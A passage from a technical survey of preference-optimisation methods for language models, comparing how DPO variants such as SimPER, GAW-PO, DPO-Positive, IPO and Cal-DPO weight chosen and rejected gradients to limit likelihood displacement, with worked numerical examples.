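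In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues divide each probability by its reference value, which turns the ratio into $\rho = e^{r^+ - r^-}$. Like BDPO, this version measures how the probabilities have changed since the start of training, and it is equivalent to DPO at the first step. They report almost the same results with the model's own probabilities alone.

The raw ratio is unusable for whole responses. In the running example, it would be $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million. Chen and colleagues cap the ratio at 2 and average the log-ratios per token before taking the exponential, because a ratio computed from sums reaches the cap too often on long responses. If both responses in the running example have 200 tokens, the averaged ratio is $e^{-0.025+0.1} = 1.08$, which gives a chosen weight of 0.0203 and a rejected weight of 0.0188. Without averaging, the cap applies and the weights are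 0.0538 and 0.0269. In both cases, the absolute push on the rejected response is stronger than under DPO, because the larger coefficient multiplies a negative $r^+$, which shrinks the effective margin and raises the loss weight.

AdaDPO therefore does more to support the chosen response than to spare improbable rejected ones. It also makes mistakes harder to correct, because the pull on the chosen response is weakest when the model has moved in the wrong direction. For example, if the rejected response has gained 0.5 log units per token relative to the chosen one, $\rho$ is 0.61.

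The cap serves as a numerical safeguard, but its value also has a large effect on performance. Chen and colleagues varied it and scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares answers with those of a baseline model and corrects for length. The win rate was 44.2% at a cap of 2, 40.5% at 2.5 and 34.9% at 10. They call the method robust between 1.5 and 2.5, although the drop from 2 to 2.5 is larger than most differences between methods in this field. The experiments cover one base model and one dataset, and Chen and colleagues describe them as preliminary in the abstract they submitted for ICML 2026.

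### SimPER

An earlier method makes the push fade without any gate. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, drop the logarithm, the sigmoid and the reference model, and train directly on the geometric means:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}} = -s^+ + s^-,$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the chosen and rejected responses. Since the derivative of $s$ is $s$ times the derivative of $\log s$, the gradient is

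$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}} = -\Big(\frac{s^+}{|y^+|}\,g^+ - \frac{s^-}{|y^-|}\,g^-\Big).$$

The weight on each response is proportional to the geometric mean of its token probabilities. A rejected response with a mean of 0.05 gets a tenth of the push that a response of the same length gets at 0.5, and the push goes to zero as the response's probability approaches zero. If $\log s^-$ falls at a rate proportional to this weight, it falls only logarithmically with time, as under NPO.

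For one-token responses, the loss has the extra factor of $p_y$ that *Anchored Policy Optimization* derives for reinforcement learning, so pushing down an improbable output causes little squeezing. Longer responses are less protected because all their tokens share one weight, so an improbable token in a fluent response still receives most of its downward push.

SimPER also weakens the gradient from chosen responses that the model considers unlikely, which is a serious drawback. If the preferred answer comes from a person or a stronger model and has a geometric mean of 0.05, SimPER gives it only a tenth of the weight of an answer with a geometric mean of 0.5. Gate-DPO and CW-DPO do not weaken the chosen gradient, and usually strengthen it. Xiao and colleagues regard the weakening as an advantage. They prove, for a version without length normalisation, that minimising the loss approximately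 minimises the total variation distance between the model and the distribution of chosen responses, and argue that this lets the model concentrate on the main part of the distribution and ignore outliers. However, an outlier may be something the model has yet to learn rather than noise in the labels.

SimPER has no weight like $c$ that shrinks as the margin grows, so a pair that the model already separates well keeps its full weight as long as both responses remain fairly probable.

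### What a low probability measures

Whether a low probability signals danger depends on how peaked the distribution is, because squeezing occurs when $p_k + p_y < \sum_j p_j^2$, and the right-hand side grows with peakedness. An absolute threshold ignores this and treats the same probability as equally dangerous for every prompt, writer and model. Suppose a thousand next words are equally plausible, each with probability 0.001. The left-hand side is 0.002 and the sum of squares is 0.001, so there is no squeezing, and lowering the probability of one word raises that of all the others. Gate-DPO would still apply a factor of 0.007 to a response made of such words, and CW-DPO a factor of 0.02. Mouiche and Bahi's toy formula has the same flaw. In a uniform distribution over 50 classes, every class has probability 0.02, which is below their threshold of 0.03, so the gate would shut off a harmless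 update almost completely.

Open-ended writing is therefore likely to trigger the gates more often than code or arithmetic, where most tokens are predictable. Unfamiliar phrasing can also trigger them. If a rejected answer makes one of the model's typical mistakes in another writer's style, the geometric mean of its token probabilities can be low enough that the gate removes most of its gradient.

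The best defence of this gating is that squeezing doesn't depend on *why* a response is improbable. Even if the tokens are unlikely because the phrasing is unfamiliar, pushing them down moves probability to the top token when the model's distribution is peaked. Fine-tuned models usually have peaked distributions, so a low probability will often coincide with a real risk of squeezing. This justifies caution about pushing such a response down, but the model still misses what it could have learned from it. Comparing $p_t$ with the sum of squared probabilities at each position would directly address the case where the distribution is flat. DPO already computes the logits needed for this comparison, but neither Gate-DPO nor CW-DPO uses them this way.

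Averaging the log-probability over tokens partly corrects for length. When Xiao and colleagues removed the averaging from SimPER, a Llama 3-8B model's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 51.0% to 44.3%. This does not show that the geometric mean is a good measure of improbability, because without averaging, the weight on a response with a log-probability of −100 is about $4\times10^{-44}$, so the model would have learned from almost nothing but very short answers. Adding a reference model to SimPER also lowered most scores, with the mathematics score falling to 45.2%. This is some evidence that absolute probability can work without a reference, at least in SimPER's loss.

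Model size and training also matter, since a better-trained model gives higher probabilities to most text. With the same default thresholds, Gate-DPO's gate was active on about 20% to 45% of examples, depending on the model and dataset. In one set of runs, Mouiche and Bahi started from models that had also been fine-tuned on the rejected responses, and used a threshold of 0.03 for the geometric mean. On Pythia-410M, the gate then barely activated and chosen responses still lost probability. They acknowledge that the threshold is sensitive to the model and dataset, and suggest monitoring the share of gated examples when either changes.

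The exact threshold seems less important in CW-DPO's results. Its CIDEr score stayed between 141.8 and 142.6 as $\ell$ went from −5 to −2, which moves the halfway point from a geometric mean of 0.007 to 0.135. But a constant weight scored 141.5 in the same setting, so the threshold may have little effect there simply because the adaptive part contributes little.

A threshold could instead be set from the data, for example at a fixed percentile of the rejected responses' geometric-mean token probabilities under the starting model. This would remove most of the dependence on model size, but it would also attenuate the same share of pairs in every dataset, even one in which no rejected response was improbable enough to cause harm.

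## Attenuating only where the two gradients conflict

Some researchers think the gradient on a rejected token should be weakened when lowering that token's probability would undo what the model learns from the chosen response. They consider low probability the wrong signal, whatever the threshold, because this conflict can also arise for tokens the model still rates as very likely. A rejected solution usually contains correct steps and ordinary phrases that a good answer also needs, and a probability gate leaves the gradient on them at nearly full strength.

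The two halves of the DPO update conflict when $g^+$ and $g^-$ point in *similar* directions, because DPO subtracts one from the other.

### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling *gradient entanglement*. In addition to the overlap condition, under which the chosen response's log-probability falls, they give a condition under which the rejected response's log-probability rises. A DPO step changes the rejected response's log-probability by about $\eta c\,(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \lVert g^-\rVert^2)$, so it rises when the inner product exceeds $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$. The inner product cannot exceed both squared norms, which leaves three possible outcomes.

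| Inner product $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared norms | rises | falls |
| Above $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ only | falls | falls |
| Above $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ only | rises | rises |

Yuan and colleagues saw both kinds of failure when they ran DPO on a summary-preference dataset. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses tended to rise together in Mistral 7B and fall together in Llama-3 8B. The cosine between the gradients of these two log-probabilities was roughly 0.8 to 0.9. At a cosine of 0.85, DPO raises the chosen log-probability and lowers the rejected one only if the shorter gradient is at least 85% as long as the longer one.

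Attenuation shifts both conditions. If the rejected gradient has a factor $a$ and the inner product is positive, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls when

$$\frac{\langle g^+, g^-\rangle}{\lVert g^-\rVert^2} < a < \frac{\lVert g^+\rVert^2}{\langle g^+, g^-\rangle}.$$

For the earlier pair with norms 1 and 2 and an inner product of 1.2, this range runs from 0.30 to 0.83.

One remedy Yuan and colleagues propose is to divide each gradient by its length, which amounts to setting $a = \lVert g^+\rVert/\lVert g^-\rVert$. This factor is the geometric mean of the two limits, so it always lies inside the range unless the gradients are exactly parallel. In the example it is 0.5, and the chosen response gains 0.4 while the rejected one loses 0.8. When the chosen gradient is longer, the factor exceeds 1 and strengthens the push against the rejected response. The drawback is that the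 method requires computing both gradients separately for every pair, whereas ordinary training computes only their weighted sum over a batch.

### Conflict at the level of tokens

The other remedy is based on an analysis of why the gradients are so similar. Yuan and colleagues consider two responses that differ in a single token in the middle. Before that token, the chosen and rejected halves of the update cancel. At the token itself, the chosen response gains probability. After it, the words are the same again but follow different prefixes, so the halves no longer cancel.

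Suppose the next shared word has probability 0.9 after the chosen prefix and 0.8 after the rejected one, and a single alternative has the remaining probability. The gradients of the shared word's log-probability with respect to the two logits are (0.1, −0.1) after the chosen prefix and (0.2, −0.2) after the rejected one. If both positions share these logits, as the analysis in effect assumes, DPO moves them by the difference, (−0.1, +0.1), which makes the shared word less likely. Its log-probability in the chosen response falls by 0.02 per unit step. This happens because the model predicts the word less confidently in the rejected response, which makes the gradient there larger. A longer shared ending repeats this loss at more positions.

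Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The probability of the chosen response rose when the answers were only "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when both answers also contained the word "sentiment", and fell further when they shared a longer ending. The gradients for the tokens "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were nearly parallel.

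These results support the role of shared tokens more than the exact inequality. In the runs with shared endings, the measured gradients satisfied the condition for the chosen response's probability to rise, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The one-word result isn't general, since Razin and colleagues saw the probability of one-word chosen answers fall when training also changed the hidden states.

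The proposed remedy is to contrast only the significant tokens. Each token would have a trainable mask that determines whether its log-ratio enters the loss, with a penalty on the number of open masks. A weakness is that all log-ratios start at zero, so at the first step the masks' only training signal is the penalty, which tends to close them. Yuan and colleagues report no experiments with either remedy.

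### GAW-PO

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, give each rejected token its own weight, and calculate it from gradients before training. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAW}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[r^+ - \sum_t w_t\, r^-_t\Big]\Big),$$

where $r^-_t$ is the log-ratio of rejected token $t$ and $w_t$ is a constant. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1.

The calculation starts from the supervised fine-tuned model, which for Dutulescu and colleagues is the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. Taking a separate gradient over all parameters for every token would take too much computation, so they use a small *probe* with about 160 million parameters. To build it, they split each weight matrix into components ordered by size and store the 64 largest as a product of two thin matrices. They keep the rest of the matrix frozen, so the model's output doesn't change. They use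 the probe only to compare gradients and never train it. The later DPO stage updates the whole model.

Next, they compute a direction for each chosen response:

$$\tilde g^+ = \sum_i \frac{g^+_i}{2(1-p_i)},$$

where $g^+_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of chosen token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. Without the division, the few tokens that surprise the model would determine the direction, because confident tokens have very short gradients. Averaging $\tilde g^+$ over all 209,000 or so training pairs gives a second direction, $\bar g^+$, which represents what chosen responses have in common.

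Each rejected token then gets the larger of two scores, which a logistic function turns into a weight:

$$s_t = \max\big(\langle g^-_t, \tilde g^+\rangle,\ \langle g^-_t, \bar g^+\rangle\big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\Big(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\Big).$$

The maximum in the denominator runs over the tokens of the same rejected response. If a token's score is positive, lowering its probability would work against at least one of the two chosen directions, so its weight falls below one half. The weights stay fixed throughout training.

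Dividing by $1-p_i$ also makes the paired score measure harm to the log-odds of the chosen tokens, because the gradient of $\log p$ divided by $1-p$ is the gradient of the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Likelihood displacement, however, is a fall in log-probability. A chosen token that falls from 0.999 to 0.998 counts about as much as one that falls from 0.5 to 0.33, although the first loses 0.001 log units and the second 0.4. A token can therefore score as harmful even when it barely affects the likelihood of the chosen response.

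### One wrong number

In this example, the question is how many apples there are in six boxes of seven. The chosen answer is "6 × 7 = 42 apples" and the rejected one is "6 × 7 = 48 apples". The scores below are invented, and each word or symbol counts as one token.

| Rejected token | Score against its own chosen response | Score against the dataset average | Larger score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
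| 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.35 |
| × | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 0.31 |
| = | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.38 |
| 48 | −9 | −7 | −7 | 0.67 |
| apples | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.27 |

The wrong number is an alternative to "42" after the same prefix, so its gradient opposes the chosen direction and it keeps the largest weight. Its share of the total weight rises from 17% under DPO to 28%. But if its score against the dataset average had been +1 instead of −7, that would have been the larger score, and its weight would have been 0.48. Taking the larger score protects useful tokens, but it can also protect a mistake that resembles good answers to other questions.

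The first four tokens are identical in the two answers and follow identical prefixes, so their gradients cancel exactly under DPO. In GAW-PO, the chosen copy keeps a weight of 1 while the rejected copy has a weight of 0.31 to 0.40, which leaves a net upward push of 0.60 to 0.69 times the loss weight. The method therefore adds some supervised training on any opening that the two responses share. Only "apples", which comes after the error, gets a downward push from DPO that its chosen copy does not exactly cancel.

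Dutulescu and colleagues show that real weights can depend on context in a similar way. One rejected answer labels each of two oxides "Strongly basic (acidic)". The token "acid" gets a low weight for the oxide that is acidic and a high weight for the other. In another answer, the first tokens of an invented drug combination get high weights, while the tokens that complete the names get low ones. These examples are hand-picked, but a method that matched words without their context could not give "acid" two different weights.

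### Every rejected token loses weight

The fraction inside the logistic function lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$ and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. A token whose gradient is at right angles to the chosen direction gets a weight of 0.5. Dutulescu and colleagues describe tokens that oppose the chosen direction as keeping weights closer to 1, but even these weights cannot exceed 0.73. GAW-PO therefore attenuates every token's gradient, and does so somewhat more where penalising the token would harm the chosen response.

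The narrow range also limits how selective the method can be. No token can have more than $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of another in the same response. If one token in a 50-token answer is wrong, it receives at most 5.3% of the total weight, compared with 2% under DPO. Its share of the gradient may be larger, since tokens that the model predicts confidently contribute little. Because each response's scores are divided by the largest one, some token is always at one end of the range, even if all the raw scores are tiny.

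As in DPO-Shift, weaker rejected terms also raise the loss weight. Suppose the weighted sum in the running example keeps 0.489 of $r^-$, which is the average weight in the paper. The effective margin falls to 4.8, and the common loss weight rises from 0.0182 to 0.0383. A rejected token with a weight of 0.73 then has a total weight of 0.0280, about 50% more than under DPO, and one with a weight of 0.27 has a total weight of 0.0103. Dutulescu and colleagues' claim that no rejected token is penalised more strongly than under DPO is true at the first step but may not hold afterwards.

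### A uniform weight of the same size

GAW-PO reduces the weight of every rejected token, so its gains could come from a smaller rejected gradient overall. Dutulescu and colleagues tested this at $\beta = 0.002$, where ordinary DPO lost almost all its benchmark performance. One control gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, which is the same as DPO-Shift with $f = 0.489$. Another drew each token's weight at random between 0 and 1. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, GAW-PO scored 47.8, the uniform weight 45.7 and the random weights 44.5.

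Roughly halving the push on every token therefore accounts for most of the recovery, and choosing the tokens by gradient adds 2.1 points. That gain falls to 1.0 point without HumanEval+, a coding test on which GAW-PO scored 75.4 and the uniform weight scored 62.4.

HumanEval+ scores also varied oddly when Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the dataset average with the averages of two, four or eight clusters of chosen gradients. The score was about 75.6 with four or eight clusters but 63.0 with two, almost as low as with the uniform weight. All three versions use gradient alignment, so something else may explain the large gap on this test.

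The random control is also harsher than necessary, because its weights vary more widely than GAW-PO's. Shuffling GAW-PO's weights among the tokens of each response would preserve their average and spread and remove only their link to the gradients. A uniform control at the more usual $\beta$ of 0.1 would also be useful.

### The counterpart in reinforcement learning

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each question, then raises the likelihood of the correct ones and lowers that of the incorrect ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that one update often barely raised the likelihood of correct answers, and sometimes lowered it. Its method, *NTHR* (negative token hidden reward), scores each token of an incorrect answer against the tokens of the correct ones. The score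 multiplies the similarity of their hidden states by the similarity of their prediction errors. This product is the inner product of the tokens' gradients in the output layer, so NTHR in effect uses that layer as its probe. Unlike GAW-PO, NTHR keeps the full penalty on tokens that score below a threshold. It multiplies the penalty on tokens above the threshold by $2\,|0.5-p|$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. In single-update tests, removing the penalty on the selected tokens entirely raised the likelihood of correct answers more than GRPO did, while sparing equally many random tokens helped only modestly. On five mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 41.9 with NTHR, 41.1 with GRPO and 40.0 when every incorrect token was attenuated. The lower average for attenuating every token comes entirely from one test, so the evidence for selecting tokens is stronger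 for likelihood than for accuracy. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, instead attribute squeezing in GRPO to penalties for improbable responses.

### How alignment relates to low probability

The two signals are less separate than this dispute suggests. Consider a chosen token $k$ and a rejected token $y$ at the same position, and let only the output layer change. If $h$ is the hidden state, the inner product of the two gradients is

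$$\lVert h\rVert^2\Big(\sum_j p_j^2 - p_k - p_y\Big).$$

This is positive exactly when the squeezing condition holds for $k$. Squeezing of the chosen token is therefore a special case of gradient conflict, and a low $p_y$ makes it more likely.

Alignment has an advantage over Gate-DPO when the distribution is flat. In the earlier case of a thousand equally likely words, the bracket is negative, so an alignment score correctly classifies the push as harmless, while Gate-DPO would almost shut it off. Alignment also detects harm from probable tokens, such as the shared endings that Yuan and colleagues studied.

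GAW-PO's score counts only harm to chosen responses. Pushing down an improbable token may take probability from good answers that resemble neither the paired response nor the dataset average. The token's score would then be near zero and its weight about 0.5, however improbable it became. Mouiche and Bahi's gate would respond to such a token if it lowered the response's overall statistic enough. Gradient alignment is the more direct signal for keeping the chosen response's probability from falling, but a probability gate offers some protection to good answers that are not in the data.

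### Cost and stale weights

A probability gate adds almost no computation, whereas GAW-PO needs three extra passes for each pair. One is an ordinary backward pass, which gives the chosen direction. The other two use forward-mode differentiation to score the rejected tokens against the two directions. Each forward-mode pass returns the inner products for all rejected tokens at once, so the trainer doesn't have to store a separate gradient for each token.

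This stage took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a full training run, so a developer who trains once uses about 2.6 times as much compute as with DPO. The same weights can serve many runs with different settings, but it takes about 32 runs to bring the extra compute per run below 5%, the upper limit that Mouiche and Bahi report for their gate. A new dataset or starting model requires new weights.

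NTHR shows that calculating gradient alignment can take much less time. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the calculation took about 22 of the 522 seconds in each training step, or 4%. NTHR reuses hidden states from a pass that GRPO already makes and restricts the calculation to words that occur in the sampled answers. The drawback is that it ignores how the tokens interact in all the earlier layers.

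NTHR also recalculates its scores as the model changes, as probability gates do. GAW-PO does not, so its scores can become wrong. Suppose four tokens begin with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20, with token 2 chosen and token 4 rejected. The bracket in the formula above is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, so the rejected token would get a weight above one half if this paired score determined it. If training later moves the probabilities to 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, the bracket becomes 0.55 − 0.26 = +0.29. Pushing the rejected token down now works against the chosen one, but GAW-PO does not change the rejected token's weight.

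Dutulescu and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients change during training. With their batch size, the weights for the last pairs in the epoch were computed from the model as it was about 1,600 updates earlier. Some relationships should last, since a correctly copied name remains useful to both answers. GAW-PO also had its best average in the sweep at $\beta = 0.002$, where the loss restrains movement from the starting model least, so outdated weights evidently did not ruin its results. But the uniform weight, which cannot go out of date because it does not depend on gradients, also held up well there. Recomputing the scores from a trained checkpoint and comparing them with the originals would show how much they had changed. This would take another 63 GPU-hours for the full dataset, or much less for a sample.

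## Supporting the chosen response or changing the optimiser instead

The case against attenuation is that the gradient from the rejected response provides half of the training signal in a preference pair. In the apples example, the token "48" marks the error, and a weaker rejected gradient corrects it less. Some earlier results fit this view. With the rejected term at half weight, DPO-Shift's models scored clearly below DPO's, and BPO did best when the rejected response could fall two or three times as far as the chosen one rose. If the problem is that chosen responses become less likely, the direct remedy is to support them and leave the rejected gradient unchanged.

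### A penalty below the reference probability

Pal and colleagues proposed *DPO-Positive* in 2024. In the form that Cho and colleagues give, it subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[r^+ - r^- - \lambda\max(0,\,-r^+)\big]\Big), \qquad \lambda>0.$$

While $r^+ \ge 0$ this is ordinary DPO. Once $r^+ < 0$, the bracket becomes $(1+\lambda)r^+ - r^-$ and the gradient is

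$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -c_P\big((1+\lambda)\,g^+ - g^-\big), \qquad c_P = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta[(1+\lambda)r^+ - r^-]\big).$$

For the pair with overlapping gradients ($\lVert g^+\rVert = 1$, $\lVert g^-\rVert = 2$, inner product 1.2), the chosen response falls under DPO by 0.20 per unit of weight on the rejected gradient, which soon switches the penalty on. With $\lambda = 2$, the chosen response then rises by 1.8 per unit until the penalty switches off again, so it hovers around its reference probability. Holding it there takes an average weight of 1.2 on its own gradient, and the rejected response falls by 2.56. The margin therefore grows by 2.56, compared with 2.60 under DPO, so the penalty stops the displacement with almost no loss of separation. MinorDPO instead holds the rejected response level.

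DPO-Positive is also closely related to attenuation. When the chosen response's probability is below its reference value, the DPO-Positive loss is exactly that of DPO-Shift with $f = 1/(1+\lambda)$ and $\beta$ multiplied by $1+\lambda$. The larger $\beta$ can increase the absolute weight on the rejected gradient, even though that weight is smaller relative to the chosen one. In the running example ($r^+ = -5$, $r^- = -20$, $\beta = 0.1$), setting $\lambda = 2$ gives the chosen gradient a weight of 0.113 and raises the rejected weight from 0.018 under DPO to 0.038. This supports the chosen response but roughly doubles the squeezing pressure on good answers outside the pair.

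Cho and colleagues make two criticisms, one of which correctly points out that the loss can still reach its lowest value if the rejected probability falls to zero while the chosen probability is anywhere above zero. With $\lambda = 2$, a chosen response can lose 5 log units without raising the loss above its starting value, provided that the rejected response loses at least 15, compared with at least 5 under DPO.

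They also say the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen probability approaches zero, but in the gradient, the relative weight on the chosen response jumps by a factor of $1+\lambda$ as soon as $r^+$ turns negative. The penalty's main weakness is that it sits inside the sigmoid, so it fades with the rest of the gradient. If $r^- = -100$ and $r^+ = -5$, the weight on the chosen gradient is only 0.00006.

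### A likelihood term on the chosen response

A supervised term outside the sigmoid doesn't fade in this way:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x), \qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\big((c+\alpha)\,g^+ - c\,g^-\big).$$

Of the methods covered so far, this one changes the rejected gradient least, since the gradient's weight at any given state of the model is exactly DPO's $c$. Any positive $\alpha$ also removes the degenerate optimum, because the combined loss then approaches zero only if the chosen probability goes to 1.

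Cho and colleagues object that the constant term dominates as $c$ shrinks. They say that with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, it is at least 10 times as large as DPO's contribution to the chosen gradient. Their arithmetic is correct, and the ratio falls to 10 only in the limit where the model has the pair completely backwards. It is 20 at the first step, where $c = 0.05$, and 55 in the running example.

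For similar responses, this can undo the preference. In the overlapping pair, the margin changes by $2.6c - 0.2\alpha$ per step, so with $\alpha = 1$ it shrinks unless $c$ exceeds 0.077. If the gradients kept their sizes, training would settle at a margin of about −12, and the model would favour the rejected response more than it did at the start.

Something like this seems to happen in practice. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) measured how often models gave the chosen response the higher length-normalised reward on UltraFeedback. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so 74.7% of the time after DPO, but only 37.7% after DPO with a supervised term, which is worse than guessing. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 80.7% and 53.2%.

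But the factor of 10 assumes that the likelihood term is a sum over tokens. Supervised fine-tuning usually averages over tokens, which gives $\alpha = 1$ an effective weight of 0.005 for a 200-token response. That is a tenth of $c$ at the first step and about a quarter of it in the running example. The rejected gradient then has 0.91 times the weight of the chosen one at the start and 0.78 times in the running example, so the growing dominance that Cho and colleagues criticise is only a mild attenuation that strengthens during training. Their criticism holds for a summed term with $\alpha = 1$, but not for likelihood terms in general.

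They also plotted the loss for a reference model with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and found that it still looked like DPO's when $\alpha$ was 0.01 or 0.1 but was badly distorted when $\alpha$ was 10. The plots show that $\alpha$ needs tuning, but not what a small $\alpha$ does to similar responses, because a plot of the loss against two probabilities doesn't show overlap between gradients. For the overlapping pair, any $\alpha$ above $0.2c$ (0.01 at the first step) makes the chosen response's probability rise. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, a supervised term prevented a drop in refusals, which is also evidence that the approach can work.

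### Finite targets

IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, takes aim at the fact that DPO never finishes with a pair. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the derivation. IPO drops the Bradley–Terry reward and maximises the probability $p$ that people prefer the model's response to one from a fixed model $\mu$, minus a penalty of strength $\tau$ for leaving the reference model. The optimum is

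$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y')\big]\Big).$$

Since $p$ lies between 0 and 1, the log-ratios of two responses can never differ by more than $1/\tau$. Under Bradley–Terry, a pair that everyone labels the same way implies an infinite difference in reward. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) traces DPO's over-optimisation to this, because an unbounded reward can overwhelm the penalty. The resulting loss is

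$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(r^+ - r^- - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

The target is half the maximum because the derivation counts each pair in both orders, with a desired difference of $1/\tau$ in one order and zero in the other, and the midpoint minimises the total squared error.

With $\tau = 0.1$, IPO's target margin is 5. The gradients for the chosen and rejected responses share the weight $2(5 - r^+ + r^-)$, which starts at 10, reaches zero at the target and turns negative beyond it. IPO therefore limits how far the rejected response is pushed down by ending the push on both responses at the target. In the overlapping pair, the chosen response has lost 0.38 log units when the margin reaches 5. Under DPO, it would lose about 4.1 by the time $c$ fell to a hundredth of its starting value.

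A method can reduce displacement without supporting the chosen response. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between the two probabilities but not how far either one moves from the reference model. For example, a pair with $r^+ = -100$ and $r^- = -105$ has zero loss.

A finite target can also stop training before the model ranks a pair correctly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model's log-probability is higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one by more than $1/(2\tau)$, a model with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair the wrong way round. For example, if $\tau = 0.1$ and the reference log-probabilities are −100 for the chosen response and −90 for the rejected one, IPO stops with the rejected one still ahead by 5.

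*Cal-DPO* (2024) sets a separate target for each response. In the form that Mouiche and Bahi give, it adds to the DPO loss two squared terms that pull the log-ratios $r^+$ towards +5 and $r^-$ towards −5 when $\beta = 0.1$. At the first step these terms give each response's gradient a weight of 10, against 0.05 from DPO, and at the minimum of the combined loss the DPO term shifts the two log-ratios by only about 0.01. Cal-DPO is therefore in effect a regression on two fixed numbers. Its pull on the chosen response vanishes once that response has gained 5 log units, whereas a constant likelihood term keeps pulling.

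Leaving out the tiny DPO term, the rejected gradient has

$$a = \frac{r^- + 5}{5 - r^+}$$

times the weight of the chosen one. This is a gate on $r^-$, like those of MinorDPO and BDPO. It is 1 at the start and closes when the rejected response has lost 5 log units, after which it reverses. It also shares their tendency to close too early on long answers.

The table gives the net weight on each gradient in the running example. A plus sign means the loss pushes the response's probability up. The losses have different scales, and common optimisers rescale gradients, so only the signs and the ratio within each row are comparable.

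| Method | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.018 | −0.018 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 2$ | +0.113 | −0.038 |
| DPO + likelihood term, $\alpha = 1$, summed | +1.018 | −0.018 |
| DPO + likelihood term, $\alpha = 1$, averaged over 200 tokens | +0.023 | −0.018 |
| IPO | −20 | +20 |
| Cal-DPO | +20 | +30 |

IPO and Cal-DPO can both push the log-probability of the rejected response back up, which scaling its gradient by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot do. They belong with the methods that restrain the push against rejected responses at least as much as with those that support chosen ones. On Pythia-410M, where DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.9, Mouiche and Bahi measured a decrease of about 1 with IPO and an increase of about 1 with Cal-DPO.

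### Supervised training on both responses

Ren and Sutherland's remedy leaves the DPO loss unchanged and prepares the model for it. Before DPO, extended supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x),$$

so the model learns to produce the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones. This sounds perverse, but it follows from the squeezing condition, $p_k + p_y < \sum_j p_j^2$. Suppose that in the four-output example, supervised training first raises output 4 from 0.01 to 0.22, at the proportional expense of the others. The left-hand side for output 2 is then 0.42 and the sum of squares is 0.39, so output 2 gains instead of losing when output 4 falls. Output 3 still loses.

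Training the model on the rejected responses before DPO keeps the whole rejected gradient and applies it while those responses are still probable. The protection is temporary because DPO soon makes them improbable again, and the method does not address overlap between chosen and rejected responses. Ren and Sutherland saw probabilities fall more slowly with it, but Mouiche and Bahi found that on Pythia-410M the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 12.2, no better than without it. The method is also open to objection when the rejected answers are dangerous, since the model has to learn them before it unlearns them.

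### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Another option is to change how the optimiser takes its steps, leaving the loss and the data unchanged. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adapts sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique from supervised learning. SAM moves the parameters a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, then applies that gradient from the original position. Researchers usually use SAM to find flat minima, which many believe generalise better.

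Luo and colleagues offer a curvature account of squeezing in Ren and Sutherland's setting of a linear output layer on fixed features. Let $p$ be the vector of output probabilities and $e = p - \mathbf{1}_y$ the residual, where $\mathbf{1}_y$ has a one at output $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The curvature of the log-likelihood loss with respect to the logits is the matrix

$$H = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top.$$

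If the feature vector has length 1, a step of size $\eta$ that pushes $y$ down changes the residual, to first order, from $e$ to $(I + \eta H)e$. The residual therefore grows fastest along the eigenvectors of $H$ with the largest eigenvalues. In the four-output example, the largest eigenvalue is about 0.38, and its eigenvector points towards raising output 1 and lowering output 2, the same change that squeezing produced.

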